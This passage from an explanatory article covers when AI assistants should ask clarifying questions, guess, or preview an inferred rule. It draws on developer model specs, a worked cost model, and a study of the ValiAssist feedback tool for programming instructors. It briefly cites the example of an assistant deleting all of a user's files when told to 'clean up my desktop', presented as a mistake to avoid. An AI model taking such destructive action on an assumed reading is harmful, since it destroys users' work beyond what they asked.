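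Precision also counts all mistakes equally, although a needless question before deleting a folder is easier to excuse than one about the colour of a chart.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version, outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. This partly matches the cost rule, since a question is more worthwhile when a wrong assumption would do more damage, but "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much damage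 justifies asking.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

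Context can make a question unnecessary. If a user's last ten spreadsheets all put the day before the month, an assistant can read "03/04/2025" as 3 April without asking. But context can also make a model more confident without adding any information about the user. In Su and Cardie's tests, adding Wikipedia passages made models ask less often, even though the passages couldn't show which version of *Annie* a user meant.

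In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic takes a similar approach. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for a reply can greatly delay long tasks, it also suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse. A reversible choice lowers W, which makes guessing more reasonable.

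### Showing the rule before applying it

Instead of asking a question or silently guessing, a system can show the user the rule it has inferred and what the rule would do. The user then only has to check a proposal. Suppose that checking takes half a minute and reveals 80% of wrong guesses, and that correcting one of these takes another minute. The remaining wrong guesses cost ten minutes each, as before. The average cost is then

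0.5 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.5 + 2.8 × (1 − p) minutes.

| Probability of the likeliest reading | Guess | Ask | Show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 min | 1.0 min | 1.6 min |
| 0.90 | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 0.8 min |
| 0.95 | 0.5 min | 1.0 min | 0.6 min |

With these invented figures, the system should ask when its certainty p is below about 0.82, show the rule first when p is between about 0.82 and 0.93, and go ahead when p is higher.

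*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind for programming instructors. A language model writes feedback on each student's code, and the instructor corrects one message. The tool infers a rule from the correction and offers to apply it to the other students' feedback.

For example, an instructor might add an invitation to office hours to a message to one student. The edit shows what to add, but not who else should get the invitation, which could be every student who failed the exercise or only those with severe problems in their code. ValiAssist writes its guess as a rule with a "when" part (the code has severe issues and the feedback doesn't mention office hours) and a "then" part (add an invitation). The instructor can edit either part or give examples of what counts as a severe issue.

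ValiAssist tries several candidate rules on the original message and chooses the one whose result is closest to the instructor's edit. This helps get the "then" part of the rule right, but it can't determine the "when" part, because a rule for every student who failed and a rule for only severe cases would both reproduce the edit. ValiAssist therefore shows which conditions hold for each submission and highlights the text that matched, so the instructor can see where the rule applies before approving the changes.

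Sixteen instructors tried ValiAssist and a version in which they described their rules in ordinary language. The feedback they approved with ValiAssist satisfied 91% of their own rules, compared with 57% for the other version. While reviewing the results, they changed or added rules an average of 2.75 times with ValiAssist and 0.44 times with the other version. When Tang and colleagues gave them faulty rules to repair, the repaired rules were right on 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the other version. The two versions differed in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing where a rule applied.

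Instructors had good reason to check, because in a separate test with 240 cases, ValiAssist's inferred rules were right about whether a message needed changing only 68% of the time. At that rate, a rule applied to 35 submissions would be wrong on about 11. The rules also missed 31% of the messages they should have changed. These misses are harder to spot than unwanted changes because there is no proposed edit to review.

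The usefulness of a preview also depends on the user's attention. One instructor using the ordinary-language version wrote five rules, never returned to them, and kept accepting revised feedback that broke most of them. When using ValiAssist, the same instructor made small corrections by hand and paid closer attention to where the feedback went wrong.
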